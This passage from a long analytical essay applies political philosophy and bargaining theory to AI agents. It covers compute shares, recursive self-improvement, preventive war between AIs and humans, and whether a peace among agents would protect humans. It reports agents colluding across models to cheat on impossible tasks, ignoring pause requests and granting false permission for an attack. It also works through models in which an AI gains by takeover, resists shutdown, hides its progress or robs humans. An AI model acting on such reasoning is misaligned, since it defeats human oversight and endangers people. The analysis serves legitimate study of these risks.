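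Their cooperation often broke down. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. They also had trouble identifying one another. After one agent accidentally posted as another, some began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys, and METR counted at least 19 that did so. A signature can show that two messages came from the same sender, but not whether that sender deserved trust. At least one agent seems to have accepted a signature without checking it. Another had doubts about the attack until a fellow agent posted permission to go ahead, which it had no authority to give.

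Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for the same way to cheat, so they had a common interest whether or not they were copies. The incident therefore doesn't show that copies naturally stick together. OpenAI also believes that the habit of communicating carried over from training in which it had taught agents to work in teams. The agents found allies among instances that OpenAI had launched, so we can learn little from this about what an agent could do by creating its own allies. The incident does show that agents can form an alliance across different models, which makes Karnofsky's answer to the balance-of-power objection harder to dismiss.

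### If every agent can copy itself

A natural objection is that copying cannot destroy equality if every agent can do it. If one agent makes a thousand copies, its rivals can do the same, and all of them will be as equal as before.

Agents that are equally able to copy themselves can still have unequal numbers of copies, because the number of instances each can run is proportional to its compute. If two agents have identical weights but one has 100,000 chips and the other has 1,000, the first can run a hundred times as many instances. People in Hobbes's state of nature cannot differ in this way, because each has one body and cannot acquire more.

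An agent that starts copying itself earlier can also end up with far more compute than one that copies itself just as well. Suppose two agents can each double their instances every day, as long as there is unclaimed compute to run them on, and one starts three days before the other. The first has eight instances by the time the second has one. It stays eight times as large as they both grow, so when the unclaimed compute runs out, it holds about 89% of what they have taken.

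Equality could return if compute were spread evenly and agents could not take it from each other. Low decisiveness would also help, since at m = 1/2 an agent that puts in a hundred times as much fighting effort wins only ten times as much. The agents with less compute could also combine, as Hobbes's weak do. But a human ally's strength stays in his own body, so he keeps it if he leaves the alliance. An agent that hands control of its chips to an alliance may not get them back, so it has more reason to hesitate to join.

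The strength of agents that can be copied therefore depends largely on who owns the compute, which at present is mostly a few large companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google has the most, with around 25% of all the compute sold since 2022 according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three-quarters of Google's share is on chips it designed itself. These figures do not cover every chip, so the exact shares are uncertain.

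The table applies the earlier formula to these holdings, using the total of 15 million H100 equivalents and the same 50-billion-parameter model. It shows what each owner could run if it used all its chips only for this purpose.

| Compute | H100 equivalents | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| The example cluster | 100,000 | 4 million |
| Google, at 25% | 3.75 million | 150 million |
| The five largest owners, at 71% | about 10.7 million | about 430 million |
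| The world | 15 million | 600 million |

On these figures, Google could run more than 37 times as many instances as the owner of the example cluster, even if both had the same model. But the world's other owners together hold three times as much compute as Google and could still combine against it. Hobbes's point about the weak joining forces therefore holds for the companies that own the chips, though it may fail for the agents that run on them.

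Owning compute is also different from using it. Epoch AI notes that Google's chips serve its cloud customers and other businesses as well as its AI laboratory. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic have relied mainly on compute that belongs to others. Most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, though Epoch AI thinks their share may become much larger within a few years. Ownership and use differ enough that Epoch AI began to estimate use separately in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

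An agent on rented chips depends on an owner who can stop renting to it. This dependence is the part of the confederate claim that still holds when agents can be copied. The owner of a data centre can switch off every copy running there, so control over chips might serve as leverage. The dependence would weaken if agents could own hardware. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to hold property and make contracts, and suggest that people might pay AIs in computing power. An agent that accumulated enough computing power, and could pay for electricity and repairs, would depend on fewer owners.

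An agent may also be able to get more out of the chips it already has. If it halves the operations it needs for each token, it can run twice as many instances without asking anyone for more hardware, as long as it has enough memory.

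## Fast self-improvement and the limit on growth

An AI agent that gets more work out of its chips can use the extra ability to find further efficiency gains and grow again. This process, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, is usually called recursive self-improvement.

Fast self-improvement matters for the bounded-growth claim, that no agent can become so strong that the others stop being a threat to it. An agent that becomes stronger by improving itself can't lose that strength to desertion, as a strong person can when followers leave.

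### How much a head start is worth

Rapid growth does not put an agent out of reach if its rivals are growing just as rapidly. Suppose a follower goes through the same stages of development as the leader, but reaches each one L months later. If capability doubles every T months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

$$2^{L/T}.$$

A leader with a four-month head start is twice as capable as the follower if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. This ratio stays constant as long as the head start and the doubling time do. Both agents could become a million times more capable while the leader remained only twice as capable as the follower. The bounded-growth claim becomes doubtful if the head start lengthens or growth speeds up.

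Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define an intelligence explosion as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Nothing physical can do that, but growth might follow such a path for a while. Suppose an agent's capability is 1 divided by the number of months left until its explosion, and the follower's explosion comes four months after the leader's. A year before its explosion, the leader is 1.3 times as capable as the follower. It is twice as capable with four months to go, 5 times with one month to go, and 17 times with one week to go. The follower is still only four months behind, but it eventually has no realistic chance against the leader.

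The size of the lead that the weaker side can survive depends on decisiveness, as it did for Hirshleifer's farmers. If capability turned directly into effectiveness in a fight, the weaker side could survive a 16-fold lead at a decisiveness of 1/2 but not at 2/3.

But measured capability is different from power. A model that scores twice as high on a programming test doesn't have twice the chance of defending a data centre, and it may have no more chips or money than before. Whether an agent has become safe from others depends on what it could do to them and what they could do to it, and no standard test measures this.

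### How fast AI systems are improving

Cunningham and colleagues name two common measures of AI capability, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, and warn that both have flaws. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

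AISI estimates that closed models lead those with published weights by four to eight months, which gives a value for L. At METR's doubling time, that lead amounts to a factor of 2.6 to 6.7.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a slower trend, in which better algorithms cut the training time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months, which makes the same head start worth only a factor of 1.4 to 1.9. Neither figure is evidence that today's leaders are too far ahead to be caught, although both measure performance on tests rather than strength in a conflict.

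The harder question is whether growth will speed up. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate keeps rising while outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, stay fixed. Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, A, which is higher when developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability, C. They measure each influence by its elasticity, ε, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Acceleration sustains itself when

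$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1,$$

where Ȧ is the rate at which efficiency improves. The first term is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below 1, because ideas become harder to find. The product is the loop through AI itself, in which better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models find better algorithms.

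In an invented example, the first term is 0.3. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.8%, the loop adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The total is 0.7, which is below 1, so growth slows down unless people keep adding researchers and chips. If models became twice as useful in research, the loop would add 0.8 and the total would be 1.1, so growth would speed up even if people added no more researchers or chips.

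This condition determines how much a head start matters. If the total is below 1, a leader that must rely on fixed inputs grows more and more slowly, and a follower a few months behind gradually closes the gap in relative terms. If the total is above 1, a lead of the same few months gives a growing advantage.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on how much engineers at AI companies say the tools help them. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. But they find ample evidence that the figure has been rising, and they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

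Rivals might not notice when the threshold is crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold using a number like the reproduction number of a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to enough further improvement to more than offset the growing difficulty of research. An AI developer could pass this point before any acceleration was visible, and could also progress rapidly without passing it, for example by buying more chips. A rival who watched only the pace of progress could therefore react too late or become alarmed for no reason.

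### What might hold a leader back

Even a self-sustaining acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues list several inputs that could run short:

- human researchers, if models can do only part of the work, perhaps because they lack a good sense of which ideas to pursue
- compute for running experiments, for running the models that do the research and for training their successors
- high-quality data

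Shortages of electricity or capital could also slow the growth of compute, and governments could restrict how developers use their systems.

Other people own many of these inputs and may refuse to supply them, so the confederate claim supports the bounded-growth claim for AI agents much as it did for people. Better software also has to make up for any shortage of hardware. An agent with 1,000 chips and methods 16 times as efficient can do only as much computing work as a rival with 16,000 chips and older methods.

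Bottlenecks offer less protection if they come late. Even a few months of acceleration would matter if it carried the leader past the point where others could stop it. The acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI systems rapidly become better at optimising AI research without becoming much better at other valuable tasks. Such an agent might be far ahead in AI research but still unable to defend its power supply.

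Followers also learn the leader's methods when researchers publish their results or change employers, and a follower who knows that something works can skip many failed experiments. This shortens the lag L. But if doubling times fell from four months to one, followers would have to cut a four-month lag to one month to keep the leader's advantage at a factor of two. An agent improving itself in secret would have no reason to publish anything, and its instances would not leave for another employer.

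*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the strategy of racing to build the first self-improving AI in the hope that it will far surpass rivals who are only slightly behind. That hope is reasonable only if doubling times become short compared with the rivals' lag. The evidence so far doesn't show that they have.

### Why a growing party cannot make a credible promise

A party that may one day be too strong to threaten is still vulnerable while it grows. Others may decide to stop it while they still can, because it cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. This is called the commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon showed that it can cause a war even when both sides agree about their relative strength, understand each other's motives and would rather avoid the damage of fighting.

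For example, suppose two parties divide one unit of resources in each of two periods. If they go to war in the first period, the war destroys 20% of the resources, and the winner keeps the remaining 80% in both periods. The rising party has a 0.2 chance of winning a war in the first period and a higher chance, q, in the second.

With only the first period to consider, the parties could easily make a deal. The rising side would expect 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 from a war and the declining side 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Any division that gave the rising side between 0.16 and 0.36 would leave both better off than fighting.

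With two periods, the declining side can expect 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28 from fighting now. To persuade it to wait, the rising side can give it the whole unit in the first period, but no more. In the second period the rising side will set the terms, and it will offer only as much as the declining side could then get by fighting, which is 0.8(1 − q). So the declining side attacks now if

$$1 + 0.8(1-q) < 1.28, \quad \text{that is, if } q > 0.65.$$

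Let q be 0.9. Waiting is then worth at most 1.08 to the declining side, so it attacks, and the rising side expects only 0.32 from the war. If the rising side instead handed over everything in the first period and 0.4 in the second, the declining side would get 1.4 and the rising side 0.6, which is better for both than war. But in the second period the rising side could break its promise of 0.4, offer 0.08 and keep 0.92. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes such a guarantee as worthless once the rising state is dominant. Hobbes made the same point about whoever performs first under an agreement.

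Fearon points out that the declining side fears what it will have to accept in peacetime once it is weaker, even if it expects no attack. His example is German leaders in 1914, who were alarmed by the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise not to press its advantage in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise.

The threshold of 0.65 depends on which side makes the offers. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, by the political scientist Robert Powell (2006), the declining side makes them. It would then have to give the rising side only 0.8q in the second period and could keep the rest, including the 20% that a war would have destroyed. With the numbers above, the declining side would attack only if q exceeded 0.9.

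Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the parties save by not fighting. If they care about the future almost as much as the present, and the division goes on indefinitely, war comes when

$$\Delta(1-d) > d,$$

where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. With d at 0.2, a rise of more than 0.25 in one period is enough. A jump from 0.2 to 0.65 would therefore cause a war, but the same rise in two equal steps would not, because each step would be only 0.225. Speed matters here because it leaves less time to adjust the terms. This is less reassuring if the rising side sets the terms, since a patient opponent then loses by waiting after almost any lasting shift.

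Taylor's solution of repeated dealings doesn't work when one attack can be final. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back.

### Preventive attacks between AI agents

One AI agent could be the rising side and another the declining side. If we use the ratio formula with decisiveness set to 1 and treat the shares as chances of winning, an agent with a 0.2 chance is a quarter as strong as its rival. To reach a 0.65 chance, it must become about 1.9 times as strong as the rival, which takes nearly three doublings if the rival's strength stays the same. That is about a year at four months per doubling, or about three months at one month per doubling. In the faster case, the rival has little time to negotiate and a strong reason to act early.

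The rising agent has a reason to limit its own growth, because this may save it from attack. Fearon notes that states in the old European balance of power sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains to avoid attack. Software is easier to share than territory, since an agent can send its rival a copy of an improved method and keep using it. The rival can test the copy, but it can't easily confirm that the sender isn't keeping a better method to itself.

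Uncertainty can postpone a preventive attack. In the two-period case, only the expected value of q matters. Suppose the declining side thinks q is equally likely to be 0.9, if self-improvement takes off, or 0.3, if it stalls. The expected value is then 0.6, and waiting can still be better than attacking. Evidence that made a takeoff more likely would then make war more likely, even though neither side had become stronger.

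States that compete to build advanced AI face the same difficulty. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's analysis to them and argues that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of war before one of them develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

### Whether people and AI would go to war

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the same model to conflict between people and AI systems. He considers systems that have goals that conflict with human ones, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. People are the declining side because the systems will probably keep improving.

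Goldstein gives three reasons to expect the power of AI agents to shift. Developers keep adding data and compute, which have improved models predictably. New abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow. And AI systems may help improve themselves. The sudden jumps worry him most, since parties can adjust more easily to gradual change. But his evidence for these jumps may be misleading, because a pass-or-fail test can show a sudden jump when the underlying skill has improved smoothly.

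Some bargains would shift power. If people allowed an AI some self-improvement as a compromise, they would give it some of the strength they feared. If the AI accepted an off switch, it would become weaker and might have to accept worse terms later. Goldstein concludes that compromise on either point would be unusually difficult.

The problem is worse if people lose less by acting early. Vermeer's study suggests that people would suffer enormous losses in destroying an AI that had already spread, whereas switching off a system in one known data centre does little damage. Suppose stopping the AI in the first period destroys only 5% of the resources instead of 20%. People then expect 2 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 1.52 from acting now, and they should act if q exceeds 0.35. An AI that foresaw this would have reason to hide its progress or to strike first.

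Goldstein also thinks the two sides would often disagree about who would win a war. AI abilities are hard to measure, there has never been such a war to learn from, and some people may refuse to believe that an AI could win. If each side overrates its chances, there may be no division that both prefer to fighting.

If a war did begin, it would be hard to limit. Human enemies often rely on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to respect, such as a river or the line between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein observes that an AI may have no civilians or cities that people could spare in exchange for the AI sparing theirs. Its data centres might even be inside human cities.

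His suggested remedies include better measurement of AI abilities, which would reduce disagreement about the odds, and a cap on their growth, which would reduce the shift in power. A cap would directly address the cause of the commitment problem, but the parties would need a way to check that everyone was observing it.

Goldstein leaves out systems far stronger than people. He says that models of strategic conflict do not apply to humans stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing in such a conflict. His analysis therefore covers the period in which the bounded-growth claim is harder to maintain but still true. If the claim became false, the strongest party would have no reason to bargain.

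*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion with a simpler model. An AI earns a reward, r, in every period until people shut it down, and the chance of shutdown is 1% per period. The AI values each period's reward at 99% of the previous period's. Cooperation is then worth about 50r. A takeover that removes the risk of shutdown is worth 99r minus whatever the AI loses by attempting it, so the AI should attempt one if it would lose less than about 49r. Saklakov argues that no stable peace is possible if the AI loses nothing by confronting people.

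His model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which removes the danger that restrains Hobbes's strong man. If the attempt worked half the time and failure meant shutdown, it would be worth at most 49.5r, slightly less than cooperation. The AI would then have reason to wait until its chances improved. The model is therefore better evidence about an agent that has already outgrown its opponents than about one that might do so later.

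### Whether an agent would build a stronger successor

An agent that could improve itself might choose not to. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) starts from the jungle model, where the strong take whatever they want from the weak, and adds an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI begins with no power but can spend resources to gain some. If each increase in power brings in more resources than the AI spent on it, the AI continues until it is stronger than every human and takes everything.

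Gans then makes two assumptions about how the AI gains power:

- **A1:** an AI can improve itself only by employing one or more other AIs with targeted goals.
- **A2:** increasing its power requires abilities that are specifically for accumulating power.

Together they mean that the paperclip AI would have to switch on another AI whose goal was power. The new AI would soon be stronger than its creator and would use all the available resources to become even stronger, so no paperclips would get made. The paperclip AI foresees this and leaves the other AI off, because it faces the same control problem with its successor that people face with it. In Gans's model, it will still employ AIs for research, since they cannot take its resources, and it will get what it needs by trade.

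A1 is doubtful for several ways an agent can grow. It can start more instances of itself, acquire more chips or run more efficiently without creating anything with a different goal. A1 is more plausible for large improvements that require training a new model, since training may change what the model pursues. Gans acknowledges that his result fails for an integrated AI that can commit itself to its original goal as it learns.

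A2 is doubtful because many abilities serve several purposes. An AI that can find flaws in software can repair its owner's programs or break into somebody else's. If research makes an AI powerful, the research AIs that Gans considers harmless may also threaten their creator. A cautious agent might then refuse to build them too, which would slow its growth more than Gans expects. Alternatively, it might acquire the research skills itself and become powerful without building other AIs.

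Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could give its successor the goal of serving it. He argues that the successor could never be certain its work was finished, so it would keep gathering power just in case. This is possible, but it depends on how the successor treats small doubts, and a capable designer might be able to prevent this.

An agent may also accept some risk of losing control. Suppose it now controls resources R and its successor would control S. If the successor keeps the agent's goal with probability c and otherwise leaves it with nothing, building the successor pays when

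$$c\,S > R,$$

provided that the agent's utility is proportional to the resources devoted to its goal. In Gans's model c is zero, so the agent never builds. But if the successor would control 20 times as much, a chance of just over 5% is enough. The greater the possible growth, the less the agent has to trust its successor.

Competition lowers the standard further. Gans's model contains only one AI, which loses nothing by staying as it is. If a rival might build a stronger successor, an agent that doesn't build one may lose what it has, so the value of waiting falls below R. Gans's argument gives an agent a reason for restraint, but that reason is weakest when several agents are competing to build stronger successors.

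### One power or several

If some agents do grow rapidly, one of them may eliminate the others before they can protect themselves. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein call the question of whether one power or several will result the polarity problem. They compare the time the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack, t_A, with the time the follower needs to prepare a defence, t_D. If the follower starts L days after the leader, a single power results when

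$$t_A < L + t_D.$$

The time needed to become capable of attacking or defending at all is assumed to be the same for both agents, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

For example, an attack might take 60 days to prepare and a defence 40. The follower could then be up to 20 days behind and still have its defence ready in time. If both agents became ten times as fast, the attack would take 6 days and the defence 4, so a lag of more than 2 days would leave the follower undefended. Faster agents therefore make a single dominant power more likely unless the lag also shrinks, just as a shorter doubling time turns the same head start into a larger advantage.

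In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustration, the lag is months, attacks and defences take days, and the probability of a single power is at least 92%. That figure follows from the assumed timings and is not a forecast. Their basic model also assumes that an attack always succeeds against an agent without a defence and always fails against an agent with one.

Defenders can do better than this by preparing early. If the follower or its owners have already stored offline copies and secured their machines, the defence may be ready before the leader can attack. Copying makes strong agents hard to destroy, but it also protects weak agents from them.

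However, rivals can survive without remaining a threat. If the leader had driven its rivals onto household devices with almost no compute, several agents would still exist, but only one would have any real power. The bounded-growth claim would then be false.

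## Whether a peace among AI agents would cover humans

Suppose no AI agent gets that far ahead. Five agents of roughly equal strength run most of the world's data centres. Each leaves the others alone because it would lose too much in a fight, an arrangement called a modus vivendi. Humans still own houses, farms and some power stations, but any of the five could take these while losing little.

The agents have no reason to fear a damaging fight with humans, so a stable peace among the agents might leave humans unprotected. David Hume, H.L.A. Hart and David Gauthier all thought that rules of conduct serve people's interests, and they considered what happens to such rules when some parties are much weaker than others.

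### Creatures too weak to resist

Hume argues in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), that rules about property and promises exist only because they are useful. He tests this by imagining circumstances in which they would have no use. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would mark off property. After a shipwreck, survivors take whatever will keep them alive, whoever owned it, and nobody calls it a crime.

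Hume imagines rational creatures living among people, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their anger. He thinks people should treat them gently, out of humanity, but would owe them no justice. The creatures could not securely own anything, because "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". He would not call this a society, since a society needs some degree of equality.

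If AI agents were the strong party, people would keep their houses only as long as the agents let them. In Hume's example, compassion restrains the strong, and Hume could assume that most people feel some. Whether AI agents have anything like it depends on how developers trained them.

Hume's condition is very strict, though. Humans who could cut the power to even one data centre could make their anger felt, so his argument would not exclude them from justice. He doesn't say how much justice people who are weaker but not powerless could expect.

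Hume writes that Europeans' advantage over American Indians tempted Europeans to "imagine" that they stood above Indians as people stand above animals, and that they abandoned justice and even humanity in their treatment of them. His wording suggests that he thought they were mistaken. AI agents could make the same mistake about humans who still had some power to resist. Hume also writes that men acting together are strong enough to deny women all property, and that in many nations they have done so, but he thinks women can usually "break the confederacy" by winning over individual men. Weak humans might likewise protect themselves by dividing the AI agents, even if they could not defeat one.

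Hume adds that justice spreads as separate societies find it useful to deal with each other, and that a being able to meet all its own needs would have no use for justice. So humans might keep some claim to justice as long as the agents had something to gain from them.

### Living under a protector

In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher Hart asks which rules any society must have if its members want to survive. He starts from several plain facts about people. One is approximate equality, meaning that nobody is strong enough to dominate the others for long without help. He thinks this fact explains better than any other why people need a system of mutual forbearance. Punishment also depends on it, because law-abiding people can punish law-breakers only if they are the stronger side.

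These facts could change. Some animals have shells that make them almost immune to attack by their own kind, and Hart observes that if people became like this, they would lose an obvious reason for the rule against killing. If some people became vastly stronger than others, the weak would have to submit "on the best terms they could make" and live under the protection of the strong. Hart expects several strong men, each with followers, who might keep an uneasy peace because each risked defeat. They might also agree on rules for matters not worth a fight.

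The five agents fit this description closely. Suppose one of them protects a town whose engineers maintain the agent's cooling pumps. The other four leave the town alone because raiding it would mean fighting its protector. The townspeople are then safe from those four, much as a farmer's cows are safe from his neighbours, but the peace does not protect them from the agent that protects the town.

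Hobbes describes a similar bargain in chapter 20 of *Leviathan*. A man who has lost a fight promises to obey the victor, who in return spares his life and leaves him free to move about. Hobbes holds that this promise, not the victory, gives the victor authority over him, and that the promise is binding even though he made it out of fear. A captive in chains has promised nothing, so he may escape or kill his jailer if he can.

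The victor can enforce this bargain by punishing the servant for disobedience, but the servant has no one to enforce it if the victor changes his mind. Hobbes also says that the victor, as master, owns whatever the servant owns and can do him no injustice, so the servant is in much the same position as Hume's creatures.

Still, the victor has a reason to keep the bargain if the servant is useful. Suppose the servant's work is worth 10 a year, keeping him alive costs 3, and guarding him in chains would cost another 4. A willing servant is then worth 7 a year to the victor and a chained one 3, so the victor does better to accept the servant's promise than to chain him. But if a machine can do the same work for 2, it is worth 8 a year, and the victor would rather have the machine. The victor then loses this reason to keep the bargain, even though the servant has kept his promise.

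Hobbes's conquered man, now a servant, coexists with his master in the sense that they live side by side without fighting. Their arrangement is even a modus vivendi while he is useful, but it protects him only as a source of work. Humans whose work AI agents could do more cheaply would be in a weaker position than the servant, because they would have nothing to offer in exchange for their lives.

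### Agreement between those who can benefit each other

The philosopher Gauthier tried to show in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that even self-interested people have reason to be moral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, he thought people disposed to keep agreements with others like themselves would win their trust, and so gain more than people who cheated whenever it benefited them.

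Gauthier also wanted to stop people from using force to improve their bargaining position before making an agreement. His proviso prohibits "bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another" (quoted in Lehning 1990, *Right constraints?*). He judges whether one party has made another better or worse off by asking how the other would have fared if the first had been absent.

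Suppose an AI agent can produce 100 units of goods alone and a village can produce 10. If the agent takes 4 units from the village, the agent has 104, more than it would have without the village, and the village has 6, less than it would have without the agent. The proviso forbids this, but it allows the agent to withhold a medicine it has invented, because the village would not have had the medicine without the agent either.

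The proviso protects people less well against being crowded out. Suppose the village draws water from a river that the agent could use entirely for cooling. If the village did not exist, the agent would have the whole river, so it is not bettering its situation by taking the village's share. Gauthier allows a party to worsen another's situation to avoid worsening its own, which seems to permit the agent to take the water. He also accepts exclusive rights to land and goods where they benefit everyone, but such rights would protect the village's water only if the agent gained something from the village owning it.

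A much stronger party also has little reason to accept the proviso. The proviso is meant to make willing cooperation possible, since people who have been robbed are unlikely to keep an agreement that locks in their losses. That matters only to a party that wants their cooperation. If the agent and the village could produce 2 extra units by working together and split them equally, the agent would gain 1. If it could seize all 10 of the village's units and lose 3 of its own in the fight, it would gain 7. Cooperating would be better for the agent only if it would lose more than 9 units by fighting.

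Lehning quotes Gauthier's statement that "Morals arise in and from the rational agreement of equals". By equals, Gauthier means people who are equally rational, though they may bring very unequal talents to the bargain. But equal rationality would not help the village, because the agent can be perfectly rational and still prefer to rob it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, parties to the agreement must be able to contribute to what society produces, or at least threaten to disrupt it. Critics object that this requirement may exclude severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject the theory as an account of morality, but the objection is much weaker when the theory is used to predict what self-interested AI agents would do.

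The philosopher Andrew Cohen proposed a way for a strong party to extend an agreement's protection to a weak one. Bob agrees to deal with Jane only if she accepts that his dog has moral claims of its own. Jane has to accept this to get the deal, even though the dog offers her nothing. An AI agent that cared about humans could make the same demand of the other four agents. This would work only while they needed its cooperation. The protection would also depend on what that agent happened to care about, an objection Julia Tanner raises to Cohen's proposal.

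### A minimum for whoever turns out to be weak

The strong may also agree to protect the weak because they might be weak themselves one day. Michael Moehler, in an article also called *Contractarianism*, imagines people who want lasting peace but cannot tell who will be stronger in future conflicts. He argues that they would accept a rule that gives each side a share reflecting its bargaining power but leaves nobody with less than they need to live, provided there is enough for everyone.

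Moehler uses the Nash bargaining solution to set the shares. In simple cases, each side gets what it would have if bargaining failed (its disagreement point), plus half of what the two sides gain by agreeing. Suppose an agent and some humans are disputing 100 units of electricity. If they fight, the agent ends up with 90, the humans get nothing and the fight destroys 10. Agreeing saves those 10 units, so the agent gets 95 and the humans get 5.

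If the humans need 8 units to live, the minimum raises their share to 8. The agent keeps 92, which is still better than fighting. If the humans need 12, the agent would keep only 88 and would do better to fight. It has reason to accept 88 only if it expects to need the minimum itself in a later dispute.

Moehler derives this expectation from Hobbes's rough natural equality, under which no one can be sure of winning every conflict. The same is true among the five agents, so they might well agree on a minimum. But they could agree to limit the guarantee to AI agents, which would protect each of them just as well and require less of them.

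### Hanson's case for shared law

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that excluding humans from such a peace would be dangerous for the agents themselves. He thinks they would keep the law that protects humans out of need rather than out of kindness, because they need the same law among themselves.

In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson (2009) compares living with robots to choosing a country to move to. A sensible emigrant would want a place where she could prosper without much fear of theft or violence. She would not look for stupid and sickly neighbours, or study surveys of the residents' values. Hanson disagrees with most of his students, who wanted future robots to be weak, stupid and easy to kill, and with experts at a workshop he attended, who thought it most important that robots have the right values.

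Hanson says that as long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be capable, law-abiding partners. Later, when people have few skills left to sell, they will live on what they own, like retirees in a foreign country, and will need the robots to respect their property. Hanson expects the robots to do so if they use the same laws with humans as among themselves.

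*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that an AI that wanted you to have what you want would be far better than one that only traded with you. This is surely right, but Hanson's argument is most useful if developers fail to build such an AI.

In a follow-up, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson asks why workers do not rob retirees, who could hardly stop them. Organising the robbery would take considerable effort and would make the next one easier, so everyone would have more reason to fear becoming a victim. Retirees also have friends, relatives and business partners who would warn them and resist. Hanson had made the same point in a 1994 essay, which argued that if short people carried out a plan to kill all the tall ones tonight, blond people might be the victims next week.

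*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains how law might protect victims even among agents without compassion. It treats law as a pledge by a very large group to side with whoever is being attacked. Anyone who wants to break the pledge has to recruit members who hold most of the group's power before word reaches someone who will report the plot. Those he approaches have reason to report it, because they risk punishment if they keep quiet.

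The essay also notes that examples like Hanson's retirees are poor evidence that law prevents robbery, because most people would not want to rob the elderly even if they could do it safely. A better test is how people treat groups they would not mind robbing, such as hated minorities. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests that even these groups usually fare better than they would without law, but offers no systematic evidence for this.

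### Whether AI agents could safely exclude humans

The agents would weigh what they could take from humans against the added danger to their own property. Let h be the share of all property that belongs to humans, and suppose that the agents own equal shares of the rest. If they take everything from humans without a fight and divide it equally, each agent's holdings grow by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-h}.$$

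Suppose also that the agents' property is otherwise safe, but that a later attack on one of them would destroy everything it had, because it would fight back. If p is the chance that the robbery leads to an attack on a particular agent, that agent's expected property after the robbery is (1 − p)/(1 − h) times what it had before. It therefore loses by joining if p is greater than h, the humans' share of all property. If humans own 2%, an agent loses by joining when its own risk of being attacked is above 2%. With five agents equally likely to be the next victim, the robbery would have to create more than a 10% chance of another attack. If humans owned 20%, each of the five would gain from the robbery unless another attack was certain to follow.

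Humans who own little might be safer than humans who own a lot, because agents would gain less by robbing them. But even a small gain is enough reason to rob them if the agents believe that one robbery will not lead to another.

AI agents might have good reason to believe that robbing humans would not lead to attacks on themselves. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that an obvious dividing line lets everyone predict who will side with whom, and that it can look like "a good stopping point on a slippery slope". If short people killed the tall people, nobody could say who would count as tall next time. But if AI agents robbed humans, the next victim would have to be an AI agent, and each agent could see that this would be a different kind of attack. The essay therefore recommends blurring the line with a wide variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, and it warns against giving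 humans and AIs separate laws.

Hanson's 1994 essay concerned uploads, or brain emulations. An upload of a grandmother would blur the line between humans and AI agents a good deal, since she would have human relatives and memories. The AI agents of 2026 blur it much less. A rule that protected only parties that run from a file would cover every AI agent and no humans.

Property might connect the two groups more closely. Suppose one agent bought its data centre from a human company. If the agents declared that human titles had never been valid, they would also cast doubt on that agent's title. They could avoid this by confirming everything that AI agents owned on a certain date, but they would have to agree on the date and on who owned what. Hanson's advice to let uploads trade, lend and work alongside people would create many such ties.

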